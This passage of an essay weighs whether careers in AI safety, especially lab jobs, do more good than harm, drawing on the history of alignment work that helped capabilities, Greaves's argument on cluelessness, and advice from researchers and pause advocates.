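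One participant defended the field by arguing that the world would be better off than it is now even if every unit of safety research brought a unit of capabilities research with it. A critic replied that nobody knows how much research makes a unit, and doubted that Anthropic would improve matters by adding one person to its alignment team and one to its capabilities team. The ratio of safety to capabilities research can also improve while time is lost, and the break-even sum measures that loss.

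### Do future recruits resemble past ones?

Marks applies the argument from the record to himself. He accepts that he should change course if Christiano and Leike, whose policy he largely follows, made things worse, and he says he won't argue that this time will be different. So the question for him is whether they did, and he is not convinced of it.

This is a demanding standard, and a good one, because it stops newcomers from relying on their good intentions, which many earlier recruits also had. But a single history is weak evidence about a policy. A good bet can lose, and a policy that did harm in 2019 may do less harm, or more, in different conditions. The conditions have changed a great deal:

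| | 2010–2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | DeepMind, later joined by OpenAI | The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies |
| Money | DeepMind raised £42 million before its sale | Five technology companies invest more than the world does in oil and gas production |
| Safety employers outside the labs | MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a few others | METR, Redwood Research, Transluce, Truthful AI, and government institutes in America and Britain, among others |
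| Who does the research | People | People and AI, with Claude leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development |

There are more labs and more money than in 2012, so a company can replace a capabilities researcher more easily, and most recruits save it less time. There are also more outside employers, which makes it easier to work on AI risk without joining a lab. Both changes weaken premise 4.

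Other changes make the old record more relevant. Bringing AI forward by a month may add more risk when dangerous systems are close. If a founder today could bring AI forward by only one month instead of six, but each month added 0.3 points of risk instead of 0.05, the harm would be the same.

Alignment research could also produce another commercial breakthrough. Ngo suspects that the next big obstacle to more capable AI may be grading work that no program can check, a problem that scalable oversight research partly aims to solve. He expects most of this research to be good enough to train current models but not to supervise much stronger ones. Marks leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, so his work is unusually close to the RLHF precedent. Ngo adds that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years ago, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through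 a problem at length before answering.

The recruits may also have changed. One participant doubts that the average MATS fellow knows the main arguments about extinction well, and would firmly advise them against even a governance job at OpenAI because they would not notice how working there was changing them. This is one person's impression, but Ngo's account gives some support to the worry about working at OpenAI. He says he and Kokotajlo benefited from working there mostly because it forced them to confront conflict and deception, but that most alignment researchers there became worse at handling both.

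On this evidence, premise 4 holds best for people who do commercially useful alignment research at a lab. It is much weaker for people who take jobs at outside evaluators. Few such jobs existed when the best-known recruits made their choices.

### Cluelessness, and the comparison with global health

*Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, shows why comparing a career in AI risk with one in global health is harder than it looks. Someone who concludes that nobody can tell whether an AI risk career does more good than harm might choose global health instead, because its benefits look more certain.

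Any action changes the future in countless ways. If you help an old lady across the road, the two of you delay other people by a few seconds. That can change which children they conceive, and everything those children go on to do. These effects do not fade with time and seldom cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps forwards or backwards at random. After 10,000 steps, the walker is on average about 80 steps from the start.

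She argues that this kind of ignorance, simple cluelessness, is harmless in decision-making. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, an equally plausible story has leaving her on the kerb lead to one. The expected effects therefore cancel out, and people can decide based on what they can foresee.

Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when there are reasons to think that one choice will tend to have much better long-term effects, different reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent young children from dying of malaria. The data on this are fairly robust, but saving children also affects population size for generations, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. She also credits Emily Clough with the worry that governments feel less pressure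 to provide health services when foreigners pay for them. Such effects could outweigh the direct benefit. The reasons on each side are of different kinds, so donors cannot assume that they cancel out.

If people try to count every consequence, then, it is also uncertain whether global health work does more good than harm. The contrast with AI is clearer for foreseeable consequences. A donor who pays for bednets can be confident of the direct benefit, though not of the later effects. An alignment researcher can't even be sure of the direct benefit, because a technique that works on today's models may fail on dangerous ones. The most likely harm also comes from the same work, since a better-behaved model sells better. AI risk careers are therefore less certain than bednets to do more good than harm in their foreseeable effects, but it is hard to say whether that remains true when people count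 all the consequences.

The historical record also changes which effects recruits can claim not to have foreseen. Greaves counts even a quite unlikely effect as foreseeable if there is clear reason to think one choice makes it more likely than another. In 2017, a researcher working on human feedback could perhaps have said that its commercial success was hard to predict. Someone starting similar work today has to consider the possibility of commercial success when deciding.

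Greaves explores what people should do when the evidence supports several probability estimates rather than one. A lab safety job might look better than a nursing job on one reasonable estimate and worse on another. A liberal rule permits both jobs, because neither is worse on every estimate, but it gives no reason to prefer either. A restrictive rule permits neither, because each is worse on at least one estimate, so it would leave someone choosing between them with no acceptable career.

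A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* thinks people should always settle on definite probabilities, and points out that similar doubts would affect decisions about one's own interests. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

A career choice depends on the sizes of the possible benefit and harm, even when the probability of each is known. Someone with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm should expect to make things worse if the possible harm is 10% larger than the possible benefit. This is a reason to prefer jobs that limit the possible harm, such as testing models without helping to build them.

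### Advice from inside and outside the labs

The career advisers at 80,000 Hours neither endorse nor rule out lab jobs in general. Marks gives more specific advice in *What just happened?* He thinks people who want to improve the world are very unlikely to do it best by speeding up their favourite AI company. He prefers safety teams at the labs, the government institutes, and independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and he thinks some lab safety researchers should perhaps leave for those outside groups.

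Marks, who works at Anthropic, thinks the case for joining a lab to influence it from inside is now weak. He argues that Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety, so one more adds little, and that employees will lose influence as AI does more of the research. He warns that lab employees may exaggerate the good a recruit could do, and advises talking the decision over with thoughtful people who don't work for an AI developer. His advice is more credible because he is arguing against a common reason for joining his own employer.

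Marks still sees value in some alignment work on commercial models, because researchers learn how real systems behave and practise deploying safety measures. But a lab can often assign that work to people who don't care much about safety, so a safety-motivated recruit may add little by doing it. Another participant thinks most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably have much more impact if they left to work for an outside or government evaluator.

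The commenter who doubted the value of extra time instead encourages people who fear AI to join frontier labs. That advice depends on believing that careful builders are much more likely to succeed at alignment and that nobody is likely to stop AI from being built. Anyone who believes both has good reason to want worried people at the labs, though Marks's point about the influence of one more recruit still applies.

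Pause advocates think stopping AI is realistic enough to work for. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI says the group has always asked for international agreements to restrict computing power through the chip supply chain, with checks and enforcement. Ngo admires the group's courage and thinks it could appeal to both left and right, but he worries that politicians might respond to its demands by passing a law in the name of a pause that let only one party, the president's favourite lab or the military develop AI. The volunteer replied that PauseAI is strongly averse to siding with any party or country, but conceded that it needs more political expertise.

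Carl Shulman has raised another objection, which Ngo quotes and rejects. Shulman thinks a pause would have much more impact later, and that a voluntary one now could leave people less willing to pause when it matters most. Campaigning for a pause does not make models more capable, so it avoids the harm that earlier recruits did. But if Ngo or Shulman is right about how a pause could go wrong, a career in advocacy could also increase the risk.
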